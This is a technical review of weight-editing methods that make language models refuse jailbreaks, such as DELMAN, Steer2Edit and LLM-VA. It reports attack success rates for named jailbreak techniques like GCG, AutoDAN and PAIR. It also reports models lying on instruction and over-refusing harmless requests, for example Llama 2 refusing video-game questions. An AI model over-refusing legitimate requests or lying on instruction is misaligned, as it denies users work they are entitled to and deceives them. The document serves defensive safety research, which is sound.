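There is some evidence that a linear map is enough for this job. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar regression for activation steering. It fitted a matrix that turns the activations of 2,000 malicious prompts into a refusal vector, and tested it on seven types of jailbreak kept out of the fitting data. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of attacks the model resisted rose from 48% to 92%. With a small neural network in place of the matrix, the share was 93%.

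### Sparse Weight Editing

Safety training often works less well in languages with little training data, as the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found across many studies. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, used regression to narrow this gap. Their edit aims to make certain neurons respond to a harmful request in Bengali, for example, as they do to the same request in English.

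A neuron here is one entry of the MLP's intermediate result, and one row of a read matrix computes its input. The models tested have two read matrices per MLP. The method works as follows:

1. Translate a set of English harmful and harmless questions into Chinese, Vietnamese, Japanese, Thai, Indonesian, Bengali and Hebrew.
2. Find the safety neurons by comparing each neuron's average activation on harmful and harmless questions. A neuron qualifies if its difference is more than two standard deviations above the average difference in its layer. It also qualifies if its difference is larger than the typical spread of its own activations.
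3. Record how the safety neurons respond to the English harmful questions. These responses are the targets, Y.
4. Run the same questions in the other languages and compute the safety gap, D = Y − W_S A, where W_S contains only the rows of W for the safety neurons.
5. Solve the regression for ΔW_S, with a penalty on changes to harmless questions and a limit on the rank, and add the result to those rows.

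Liang and colleagues first tried amplifying the English safety neurons, which reduced harmful answers in several languages, but unevenly. The sets of safety neurons overlapped less for languages with little training data, so amplifying the English set could strengthen a pattern that did not fit the language. The regression can change the pattern as well as its strength.

Step 4 leaves out the MLP's nonlinear function, which reduces most negative neuron values to nearly zero. Liang and colleagues match the values before this function, which makes the problem linear. A perfect match there means the values after the function match too, but if the match is only partial, the regression may needlessly reduce errors that the function would have erased. The English targets must also come from before the function, or the gap would not be zero even for an English request.

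The formula includes a penalty with a finite weight that reduces the edit's effect on harmless questions but does not rule it out. This penalty is called a null-space constraint, a name that suggests the edit cannot affect those questions.

### Results across languages

Liang and colleagues tested the edit on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, translated into the same languages. A separate model judged whether each answer was unsafe. They also compared the edit with MPO, a gradient-training method that transfers safety behaviour from English to other languages. The first four columns of numbers give attack success rates in percent, averaged over the eight languages. The last two give the effect of the edit alone on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, and M-MMLU, a multilingual general-knowledge test.

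| Model | Unedited | Edited | MPO | MPO and edit | Mathematics | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 | 18.6 → 18.4 | 26.5 → 27.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 | 32.8 → 32.8 | 37.1 → 37.0 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 60.9 | 47.7 | 30.4 | 19.0 | 7.8 → 5.3 | 32.7 → 31.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 21.4 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 21.0 → 20.3 | 41.6 → 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 27.5 → 25.1 | 41.6 → 41.9 |
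| Qwen2.5 3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 31.0 → 30.9 | 47.2 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 32.0 → 31.6 | 49.4 → 49.2 |

The edit lowered attack success in all seven models, by a fifth to two thirds. It did better than MPO training in the two Llama models and worse in the five Qwen models. Combining the two gave a lower rate than either alone in every model.

The effect varied widely between languages, which the averages do not show. In Qwen2.5 7B, attack success in English fell from 5% to 1%, but in Bengali it was still 19%, down from 31%. In Hebrew, attack success rose slightly for both Llama models, from 35% to 37% and from 12% to 15%. Each increase amounts to six or seven requests out of 313 and could be chance, but the edit clearly did not help there.

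Liang and colleagues call the test zero-shot, meaning that the edit was not computed from the test prompts. However, the fitting data included all eight languages, so the results do not show whether the edit works in a new language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a harder test of a training method, in which only four of the ten test languages were in the training data. Safety improved in the unseen languages too, including those with few resources. Another limitation of the Sparse Weight Editing test is that its requests were translated directly, without a persona or scenario around them, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks that use one.

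The models mostly kept their general ability, although the smallest Qwen model lost about a third of its mathematics score. Llama 3.2 1B's knowledge score had little room to fall because it was already close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Neither test measures refusals of harmless requests, which are the most likely side effect.

Rank had little effect on attack success, which stayed between 14.9% and 17.5% in Llama 3.2 1B for ranks from 4 to 512, with no clear trend. A rank of 4 therefore seems to be enough, and the results show no sign that higher ranks cause overfitting.

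The penalties mattered much more. Liang and colleagues removed two components in turn, which they call UtilityAnchor and Regular. Without Regular, the same model's mathematics score fell to 0.1 and attack success rose to 68.6%, far above the unedited model's rate. Without UtilityAnchor, attack success was 17.3%, about the same as with both components, but the mathematics score fell to 11.0. The paper does not define the two components precisely. If UtilityAnchor is the penalty on harmless prompts and Regular is the ridge term, the results fit the theory, in which the ridge term keeps the edit from becoming large enough to break the model and the penalty keeps it from disturbing ordinary tasks.

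### English activations as targets

The method assumes that the English pattern will also produce refusals in other languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) examined whether languages share refusal directions. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated its tests on Qwen2.5-14B with three lower-resource languages. Adding the English refusal vector reduced compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

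An English target may therefore have only part of the desired effect in the languages that need it most. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) likewise found that prompts in such languages connect only weakly to the activation patterns that English safety training produced, though its evidence is correlational.

English still seems a better source than the target language. Ivanova computed directions from Bashkir and Tajik prompts and removed them from the activations, with no reliable effect on refusal, even in the same language. When a model rarely refuses in a language, there is little refusal signal to copy from it. Ivanova used a single fixed vector, so a regression fitted to each language's own activations might transfer more of the English behaviour.

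### DELMAN

*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) chooses the targets differently, using an existing method for correcting facts to link harmful words to a refusal. That method treats the write matrix of an MLP as a lookup table. The vector entering the matrix is a key, such as the representation of a person's name, and the vector it returns is a value, such as information about that person. DELMAN stores new pairs in which the key represents a harmful word or phrase and the value leads to a refusal.

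For each of 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, GPT-4 picks out the word or phrase that makes the request harmful, then writes five harmless sentences containing it. The key is the average of the vectors that enter the write matrix at that word when the model runs on these sentences.

With the harmful request as input, 25 steps of gradient descent find the value by adjusting the output vector at that word until the model is likely to reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A second loss term keeps the model's answer to a neutral question, such as "What is a bomb?", close to the original. These steps change only the vector, not the weights.

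A formula then computes the weight change from all the keys and values together:

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This is the regression solution again. The inputs are the keys K, and the desired shifts R are the new values minus the current outputs. The matrix C replaces both the penalty on harmless inputs and the ridge term. It summarises the keys from Wikipedia text, so the edit avoids changing the model's response to ordinary writing. DELMAN divides the change between layers 7 and 8 to keep each part small.

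In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) derived this formula and showed why it helps to solve for all the pairs together. They stored 10,000 facts in a model with six billion parameters. The edited model recalled 96.7% of them, and 89.7% when they rephrased the question, while its accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed. With an earlier method that stored the facts one at a time, the model recalled only 21.0% of them, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

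#### Results on unseen attacks

The DELMAN paper fits the edit to plain requests and tests it against three jailbreak attacks: PAIR; GCG, which appends an adversarial suffix; and AutoDAN, which evolves whole jailbreak prompts by automated search. It applies each attack to requests from HarmBench and three other datasets. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training, before and after the edit.

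| Attack | HarmBench (used for fitting) | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92 → 11 | 89 → 2 | 89 → 17 | 94 → 1 |
| AutoDAN | 69 → 4 | 78 → 2 | 73 → 8 | 83 → 5 |
| PAIR | 80 → 10 | 75 → 5 | 77 → 11 | 86 → 5 |

The edit worked about as well on the unseen datasets as on the one that supplied its keys. GCG had succeeded up to 46% of the time on Llama 2 7B, but after the edit no attack on that model succeeded more than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this transfer to the heavy overlap in keys between datasets and types of harm. They did not test attacks that hide the harmful words, for example in program code or a cipher, and such attacks might produce quite different keys.

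The edit had little effect on Vicuna's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality marked out of 10. Vicuna's score rose from 6.77 to 6.84, while Llama 2's fell from 6.89 to 6.31. LED, a fine-tuning defence, reduced successful attacks on Vicuna nearly as much as DELMAN on average, but lowered the model's MT-Bench score to 3.70.

Attack success alone reveals little about an edit, as a control experiment on Llama 2 shows. The experiment repeated the procedure using an ordinary word from each request, the third from the end, as the key instead of the harmful word. GCG still succeeded only 1% to 3% of the time, probably because the edit pushed the model toward refusal in general, but the MT-Bench score fell to 5.09. Choosing harmful words as keys therefore mainly protected ordinary conversation.

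It may not protect harmless questions that contain those words. The optimisation includes only the simplest such questions, of the form "What is …?", and no test measured how often the edited model refuses questions about the history of the atomic bomb or how to kill a computer process.

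## Choosing which layers, heads and neurons to edit

Published edits differ in how much of the model they change. ROSI changes every write matrix by the same rule, while DELMAN changes the MLPs of only two layers. If only some components affect refusal, editing the others adds side effects on ordinary answers without increasing refusals. An engineer therefore has to decide where to edit and how strong each edit should be.

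### Where models compute refusal

One way to find the weights behind refusal is to copy weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) did this in *Localizing Safety Alignment* with two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 7 billion parameters and one based on Llama with 8 billion. They tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, using 30 from each of three benchmarks.

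Copying all the MLP weights produced between 4 and 27 refusals out of 30, at least 2.7 times as many as copying all the attention weights. In a larger test on the Qwen pair, copying the MLP weights produced 61 refusals on 100 harmful prompts, compared with 8 for the attention weights. It also caused more over-refusal, with 33 refusals on 100 harmless prompts chosen to provoke it, compared with 2 for the attention weights. The comparison somewhat favours the MLPs because they hold roughly four to seven times as many weights as the attention blocks in these models.

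Zong and colleagues then copied the MLPs in groups of four layers, each time adding the group that raised refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches. The evidence for this ranking is good for the Qwen pair, where those layers alone produced 3 to 10 refusals out of 30, but weak for the Llama pair, where they produced at most 2. Adding more layers did not always help. On one benchmark, adding the last of the seven groups in the Qwen pair reduced refusals of harmful prompts from 24 to 19 and raised refusals of harmless ones from 9 to 11.

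*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures recognising harm separately from producing a refusal. The researchers compared 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with their chat versions. To measure recognition, they trained linear probes on what each attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream just before and just after each block into scores for possible next words. They used these scores to check how much the block favoured words that open refusals over words that open compliant answers, and whether it did so more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

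The probes detected harm more easily in the attention outputs than in the MLP outputs, especially in early layers, but the MLPs contributed more to refusal than attention did in all 18 chat models. Chat training did not make harm consistently easier to detect, but it strengthened the MLPs' contribution to refusal in every pair of base and chat models. The median share of that contribution from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%.

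To test whether the two stages are connected, Weng and colleagues ran models on harmless prompts but replaced the attention outputs in some layers with those from matched harmful prompts. In a further run, they also restored the original MLP outputs in some later layers. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts the models refused with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

| Model | Normal run | Attention outputs from harmful prompts | Same, with original MLP outputs restored |
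|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, the attention outputs carried a signal that led to refusal, and most of its effect passed through the later MLPs. In Qwen3.5, the replacement had no effect. Restoring attention outputs at the same later layers removed much less of the shift toward refusal words than restoring the MLPs did, and in two of the three models tested it increased the shift. Restoring a random set of later MLPs still removed 30% to 84% of the shift, compared with 64% to 87% for the selected set, so the effect depended only partly on the exact layers.

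The two studies agree that MLPs matter most for producing refusals but disagree about depth, possibly because of how they measured it. Decoding the residual stream into words favours late layers, because a middle layer can hold information that later layers have yet to turn into words. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) is a method that restricts refusal edits to selected components. Its attribution scores also point to the MLP write matrices, but mainly in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer, with the middle layers largely untouched.

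*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that single components have little influence on refusal. The test replaced one attention head's output on a refused prompt with its output on an answered one. Replacing the output of two of the strongest heads, one at a time, turned only 3 of 49 wrongful refusals into answers for each head. On harmful requests, none of the heads tested changed any of 10 refusals. This suggests that refusal is spread over many components, so the others are usually enough to produce a refusal when one is removed.

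### What localisation proves about editing

Copying weights identifies components that can add refusal to a model that lacks it, and restoring outputs identifies components that pass on a particular signal. Neither experiment tests the effect of adding a new vector to a component's output.

The best place for an edit can differ from the place where refusal normally arises. Weng and colleagues increased refusals by changing attention outputs, even though the MLPs contribute most of the refusal signal. An edit can also work many layers before the ones that turn detected harm into a refusal, because later layers receive its output. In the ROSI experiments, randomly chosen layers worked about as well on average as selected ones. Localisation can therefore suggest candidates, but finding the best one requires comparing finished edits.

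### Steer2Edit

*Steer2Edit* uses a steering vector to decide how strongly to edit each attention head and each MLP neuron. It treats each head's slice of the attention write matrix, and each neuron's column of the MLP write matrix, as a separate component W that turns an input h into an output Wh.

For the safety edit, the researchers computed one steering vector for each layer's attention block and one for its MLP block. Each vector is the block's average output when the model refuses harmful requests from AdvBench, minus its average output when the model answers ordinary requests from Alpaca. The two sets of requests are not matched, so the vectors probably also reflect differences in topic and wording.

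The score of a component is the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the component's output for its average input μ:

g = cos(v, Wμ)

A positive score means that the component usually writes toward refusal, and a negative score means that it usually writes against it. The cosine ignores the length of the output, which varies a lot between layers. Each component then receives a rank-one update:

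ΔW = λukᵀ, with u = v/‖v‖ and k = Wᵀu/‖Wᵀu‖

Setting u along v ensures that the edit changes the output only along the steering vector. The choice of k makes the change proportional to what the component already writes along v for the input in question. Multiplying out gives

u·W′h = (1 + λ/‖Wᵀu‖)(u·Wh)

so the edit simply amplifies or weakens the component's existing contribution to refusal.

The strengths λ come from an optimisation that rewards agreement with the scores and penalises large or numerous edits. It maximises

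Σgλ − ρ[αΣ|λ| + ½(1 − α)Σλ²]

where the sums run over all components. The term with |λ| keeps most edits at zero, and the term with λ² keeps the rest small. For a component with a positive λ, setting the derivative to zero gives g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ = 0. The general solution is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / [ρ(1 − α)]

With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, typical values for attention in Llama 2, the threshold ρα is 0.16. A head with a score of 0.26 gets λ = 2.5, a head with 0.10 gets no edit, and a head with −0.20 gets λ = −1. The method strengthens heads that promote refusal and weakens heads that oppose it. Because λ always has the same sign as g, each edit pushes the output for an average input toward refusal, which ROSI's formula does not guarantee. On an unusual input, the edit can still push away from refusal. For example, if a jailbreak makes a head that normally promotes refusal write against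 it, the edit amplifies that effect.

#### What the 17.2% measures

The abstract reports that *Steer2Edit* beats the strongest steering method by 17.2% in safety at matched task performance. Safety is the average of the model's refusal rates on AdvBench requests turned into jailbreaks with GCG and with ADV-LLM, a stronger attack that trains a language model to write adversarial suffixes. Task performance is the mean accuracy on three tests of school mathematics, programming and common sense. The 17.2% is an average over Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B, and appears to be in percentage points because the paper expresses its other comparisons that way.

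The percentage therefore compares an edit with steering at an equal loss of ability, and that loss may not be zero. The table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat and includes two steering methods, ITI and AUSteer, that also select individual heads or neurons.

| Method | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| ITI, balanced setting | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2 | 30.2 |
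| AUSteer, safest setting | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| *Steer2Edit* | 88.2 | 28.0 |

In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the edit raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered task accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a newer model that also accepts images, refusals rose from 73.9% to 98.2% and accuracy hardly changed. AUSteer's good results suggest that part of the advantage comes from selecting which components to change, whether the change is made to the weights or the activations.

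Task accuracy is also a poor measure of over-refusal. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, the edit raised Llama 2's refusal rate from 60.1% to 66.4%. With steering, the model refused a similar share of these requests, 65.8%, but only 60.5% of jailbreaks.

#### Why selection mattered

The researchers also changed one part of the method at a time. Removing the threshold, so that every component received an edit, broke Llama 2, which then refused 0.05% of jailbreaks and whose task accuracy fell to 6.3%. Thousands of small edits add up to a large one, so the failure may be due as much to the edit's total size as to its spread. ROSI's equally widespread edit did little damage. Replacing the cosine with an unnormalised score was nearly as damaging as removing the threshold, because layers with large outputs then received most of the edit. Replacing k with the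 average input kept refusals at 87.9% but lowered task accuracy from 28.0% to 21.8%, which shows the benefit of making the strength depend on the input.

The best safety edits changed a small number of attention heads, mostly in later layers. Editing only attention worked nearly as well as editing both attention and MLPs, while editing only MLPs gave smaller gains. The smaller gains may reflect how the method divides the network into components. An MLP has thousands of neurons, and if each contributes a little, most will score below the threshold. This would reconcile the result with the evidence that MLPs produce refusals. DELMAN's results show that MLP edits can work.

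### Rescaling weights that respond to a harmful instruction

An edit can also weaken weights that are unusually active when the model follows a harmful instruction, without using a steering vector. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions to give false answers and instructions to give sexist ones.

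For falsehood, they wrote two versions of each of 25 general-knowledge questions, one asking for a false answer and one for a true answer. Some versions asked the model to lie outright, while others presented the false answer as fiction or as an honest mistake. They also made pairs from 24 true or false statements. For sexism, they paired instructions to answer 25 questions about gender in a sexist way with instructions to answer them fairly.

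The calculation goes through each weight matrix in the attention and MLP blocks. For each input entry j, let fⱼ be its average activity under the harmful instruction and tⱼ its average activity under the acceptable one. The activity for one prompt is the square root of the sum of the entry's squared values over all tokens. The contrast is

cⱼ = q(fⱼ − tⱼ/r), with q = r/(1 + r)

In the falsehood tests r was 0.37, so the contrast is positive only if the entry is at least 2.7 times as active under the harmful instruction. An entry with activities of 6 and 2 qualifies, and one with 4 and 2 does not. The score of a weight is its size times the contrast of its input:

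sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ|cⱼ

The method selects the highest-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix and multiplies them by 1 + α. An α of −0.5 halves them, −1 sets them to zero, and −1.25 reverses their sign and shrinks them to a quarter of their size.

#### Results on falsehood and sexism

The researchers tested models from five families on two honesty benchmarks, LIARS' BENCH and AI Liar. They measured honesty as the percentage of answers that agreed with what the unedited model says when asked plainly. The table shows results on test items the researchers did not use to build or tune the edit. Each arrow goes from the unedited model's score to the edited model's score.

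| Model | Honest, LIARS' BENCH | Honest, AI Liar | Sexist answers | Sexist, fairness instruction only | Sexist, edit and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 → 87.7 | 27.7 → 90.5 | 84.5 → 32.8 | 37.9 | 5.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | 68.4 → 90.8 | 47.8 → 78.5 | 15.5 → 3.4 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3 3B | 80.9 → 90.8 | 73.3 → 79.0 | 50.0 → 21.6 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| OLMo 2 (7B for honesty, 1B for sexism) | 51.1 → 72.5 | 65.1 → 84.3 | 72.4 → 48.3 | 62.1 | 34.5 |
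| Qwen2.5 3B | 81.7 → 94.4 | 66.5 → 81.7 | 67.2 → 15.5 | 23.3 | 5.2 |

On every model, the edit beat every alternative, including steering and an instruction to be honest. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points on LIARS' BENCH and from 0.5 to 10.0 on AI Liar, and was statistically significant in three of the five models. The edit alone lowered the average sexism rate from 57.9% to 24.3%, and the fairness instruction alone lowered it to 30.2%. Together they lowered it to 11.9%, so an edit can replace a safety instruction or add to its effect.

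The edit also worked on formats it wasn't built from. In a separate test on four models, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues wrote facts in seven formats, built each edit from 200 pairs in one format and tested it on new facts in the others. In formats with a single request, edited models answered honestly 95.8% of the time, compared with 83.4% for steering and 65.3% for the unedited models. The edit was less reliable in conversations with several turns, where it made Llama and Qwen more honest but Phi and Falcon slightly less honest.

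Scoring weights by their activity under only one of the two instructions, instead of by the contrast between them, at least doubled perplexity. Among the selected 4% of weights, those with positive scores produced all of the improvement.

Some of the improvement came from the models following instructions less closely in general. Four of the models became 8 to 29 percentage points less likely to write false statements when asked to for a legitimate reason, such as fiction. The sexism edit made Llama and Qwen worse at following harmless style instructions, and it also made Llama more honest when a prompt told it to lie. Neither test involved refusing dangerous requests, so it is still unknown whether the method would work for that.

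### Placing an edit where it disturbs least

*Steer2Edit* requires the output to change only along the steering vector. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, a report on adapting large open models for professional work, relaxed this requirement to reduce side effects. Their aim was to change how a model answers politically contested questions. They computed a difference of means v, scaled to length 1, between prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour and neutral ones, then removed it with a rank-one edit:

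ΔW = b(vᵀW), with v·b = −λ

Here λ is the fraction of the direction to remove. Ordinary projection sets b = −λv, but the condition fixes only the part of b that lies along v, so the engineer can choose the rest.

The researchers used this freedom to spare the entries of the output that matter most for the model's predictions. They estimated the importance of each entry i with its Fisher information Fᵢ, the average squared effect of a small change in that entry on the log probability of the next token. They then set

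bᵢ = −(λ/s) × vᵢ/hᵢ

where hᵢ is Fᵢ plus a small constant that prevents division by nearly zero, and s is the sum of vᵢ²/hᵢ, which makes v·b equal −λ.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 4), so changes to the second entry are four times as disruptive as changes to the first. Ordinary projection removes the whole direction with b = (−0.6, −0.8), for a predicted disturbance of 1 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.64 = 2.92. The new formula gives b ≈ (−1.15, −0.38), which removes the same amount along v with a predicted disturbance of 1.92, about a third less.

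Chen and colleagues' method reached the same level of unwanted behaviour as ordinary projection with 51% to 80% less KL divergence from the original model. Each method had 201 trials to find the best direction, place and strength. However, the search used with ordinary projection tried to minimise a narrower measure of divergence, based on a single token and fewer prompts, so some of the advantage may come from this difference in the search. Reversing the sign of b in the same formula could add a refusal direction, but the report does not test this.

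### Sweeping place and strength

Researchers can use a validation sweep to compare choices of layers, heads and neurons for a particular model. Each edit needs only one calculation, so most of the work is in generating and judging answers.

1. **Set limits on side effects first.** One option is a cap on KL divergence, as in ROSI. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues kept perplexity below 1.15 times its original value. A limit on refusals of harmless requests belongs here too.
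2. **Choose a few places.** Reasonable candidates are windows of neighbouring layers at several depths, attention and MLP blocks separately, and the components with the highest scores. A random set of the same size is a useful control.
3. **Try widely spaced strengths in each place.** The *Steer2Edit* researchers tried five values for each of three settings, or 125 combinations. They ran every edited model on 20 short prompts and discarded those that gave broken answers.
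4. **Test the remaining edits.** The validation prompts should include direct harmful requests, several kinds of jailbreak and harmless requests that resemble them.
5. **Compare places at equal side effects.** The same α can be a large change in one layer and a small one in another.
6. **Search more finely around the best settings.** If several strengths give similar refusal rates, the weakest is the safest choice. The engineer then fixes all the settings before using any held-out prompts.

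Ranking edits by refusals alone would favour the strongest ones. *Steer2Edit* ranked its edits this way, which may partly explain the loss of task accuracy in Llama 2.

The clearest signs that an edit is too strong are repetition, nonsense and apologies in reply to ordinary questions. Another is a refusal rate that falls as strength rises. *Steer2Edit* reports that when the strength of ordinary steering on Llama 2 70B was increased from 1.5 to 2.0, refusals of jailbreaks fell from 79.4% to 57.7% and task accuracy fell from 37.9% to 23.0%. Attack success may not reveal this failure, because a judge will rarely count a meaningless answer as harmful. An engineer should count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately, and read a sample of each.

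## Keeping the model willing to answer harmless requests

Most of the edits described so far make a model more likely to refuse requests, including some harmless ones. This over-refusal mainly affects requests that resemble harmful ones. Attack success rate is a poor predictor of over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. On the OR-Bench benchmark, over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%.

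### Measuring over-refusal with XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) has 250 harmless questions that share words with harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others put violence in a safe setting ("How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?") or ask about history, definitions or fictional characters. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these questions, so *XSTest* also has 200 harmful counterparts, made by changing as few words as possible.

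Every answer was read, and partial refusals, which partly refuse and partly help, were counted separately from full ones. The table gives percentages for three models from 2023.

| Model | Harmless, full refusal | Harmless, partial refusal | Harmful, full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 14.0 | 15.6 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2 70B with safety prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 99.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
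| Mistral 7B with safety prompt | 9.6 | 9.2 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4 | 2.0 | 97.5 |

With its safety prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions about safe settings such as video games. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, in which an alarming word triggers a refusal regardless of the rest of the sentence.

The measured refusal rate also depends on who or what judges the answers. For Llama 2 with the safety prompt, human readers found full or partial refusals in 59.6% of answers. A search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" gave a rate of 48.4%, and a GPT-4 judge gave 36.0% because it missed most partial refusals. The phrase search also counted a helpful answer about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear".

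XSTest contains only single-sentence English questions, with no personas or longer conversations. Röttger and colleagues point out that the test can reveal a weakness, but a good score does not prove that the model is well calibrated.

### Why knowledge benchmarks can miss it

Few questions in a general knowledge test resemble harmful requests, so a model can refuse many harmless prompts that look risky and keep its score. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) measured such refusals for four run-time steering methods. They started from 50 harmful prompts that each model had answered. For each prompt, an AI model wrote 19 harmful variants and ten harmless neighbours, five that kept the prompt's structure and five that reused its harmful words. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent.

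| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 97.1 | 68.3 |
| Constant refusal vector | 88.4 | 47.8 | 62.1 |
| CAST | 81.5 | 70.8 | 68.2 |
| AdaSteer | 88.5 | 65.3 | 62.5 |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

CAST adds a refusal vector only when the activations match a stored pattern. It barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the model stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

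A model can also keep answering harmless questions but fail at other harmless tasks. When Sheng and colleagues tested CAST on the same model, it still answered 90.0% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 92.4%, but its score on two sets of mathematics problems fell to zero. They think CAST's rule misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. An engineer therefore needs to test the model on both harmless questions and ordinary tasks such as mathematics.

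### LLM-VA

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VA*, try to reduce jailbreaks and over-refusal with the same weight edit. Like earlier work that separated harmfulness from refusal, they find one direction for whether the input is safe and another for whether the model will answer. They then edit the weights so that the second depends on the first:

1. Run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, and record the output of every attention and MLP block. Label each prompt by whether the model answered it.
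2. For each block, train two support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that place a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. One separates harmless from harmful prompts and the other separates answered from refused ones. The unit vectors perpendicular to these boundaries are v_b, which points toward harmless, and v_a, which points toward answering.
3. Select the blocks whose classifiers are accurate and whose directions agree with those in the final residual stream. The researchers selected 30 to 60 blocks per model.
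4. Edit the write matrix W of each selected block.
5. Measure the directions again and repeat.

#### The formula

The edited matrix W′ has to satisfy, for every input z,

v_a·W′z = k(v_b·Wz)

The number k is the standard deviation of the block's outputs along v_a divided by their standard deviation along v_b, which puts the two on the same scale. This condition restricts only the part of the output along v_a. Changing anything else would make the edit larger without helping, so the smallest solution is

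ΔW = v_a(k v_b − v_a)ᵀW

This rank-one update replaces whatever the block wrote along v_a with a scaled copy of what it wrote along v_b.

For example, let v_a = (1, 0), v_b = (0, 1) and k = 0.5. A positive first entry means the model tends to answer, and a positive second entry means the request looks safe.

| Request | Original output | Edited output | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that looks harmful | (2, −4) | (−2, −4) | Answer becomes refusal |
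| Harmless request that looks safe | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | Refusal becomes answer |
| Jailbreak that looks safe | (2, 2) | (1, 2) | Still an answer |
| Harmless request that looks harmful | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | Answer becomes refusal |

The edit corrects the first two cases because the safety signal is right and the unedited model had not acted on it. It also makes the model follow the signal in the last two cases, where the signal is wrong.

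#### Why the step has to be repeated

If v_a and v_b are perpendicular, applying the formula again with the same vectors changes nothing, because the condition already holds. But editing one block changes the inputs to all later blocks, which shifts their directions. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the directions again after each round, for up to 30 rounds, and keep the version that does best on validation prompts. The smaller Phi-4 model did best after about 19 rounds and then got worse, while Qwen3 14B was still improving after 30.

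The researchers found v_a and v_b to be nearly perpendicular throughout all 12 models they tested, and concluded that models compute separately whether a request is safe and whether to answer it. The angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Both vectors did classify prompts accurately, so they are not random. But the harmless prompts came from ORFuzzSet, a collection of prompts that provoke over-refusal, so harm and refusal are less closely linked in this sample than usual.

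#### Results

The 12 models came from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Phi and Qwen families and had 3 to 15 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared LLM-VA with four steering methods: a constant answer vector, AlphaSteer, a variant of AlphaSteer, and SCANS, which adjusts its steering according to whether the request looks harmful. The test set had 50 prompts from each of four datasets, two of harmful prompts and two of harmless ones.

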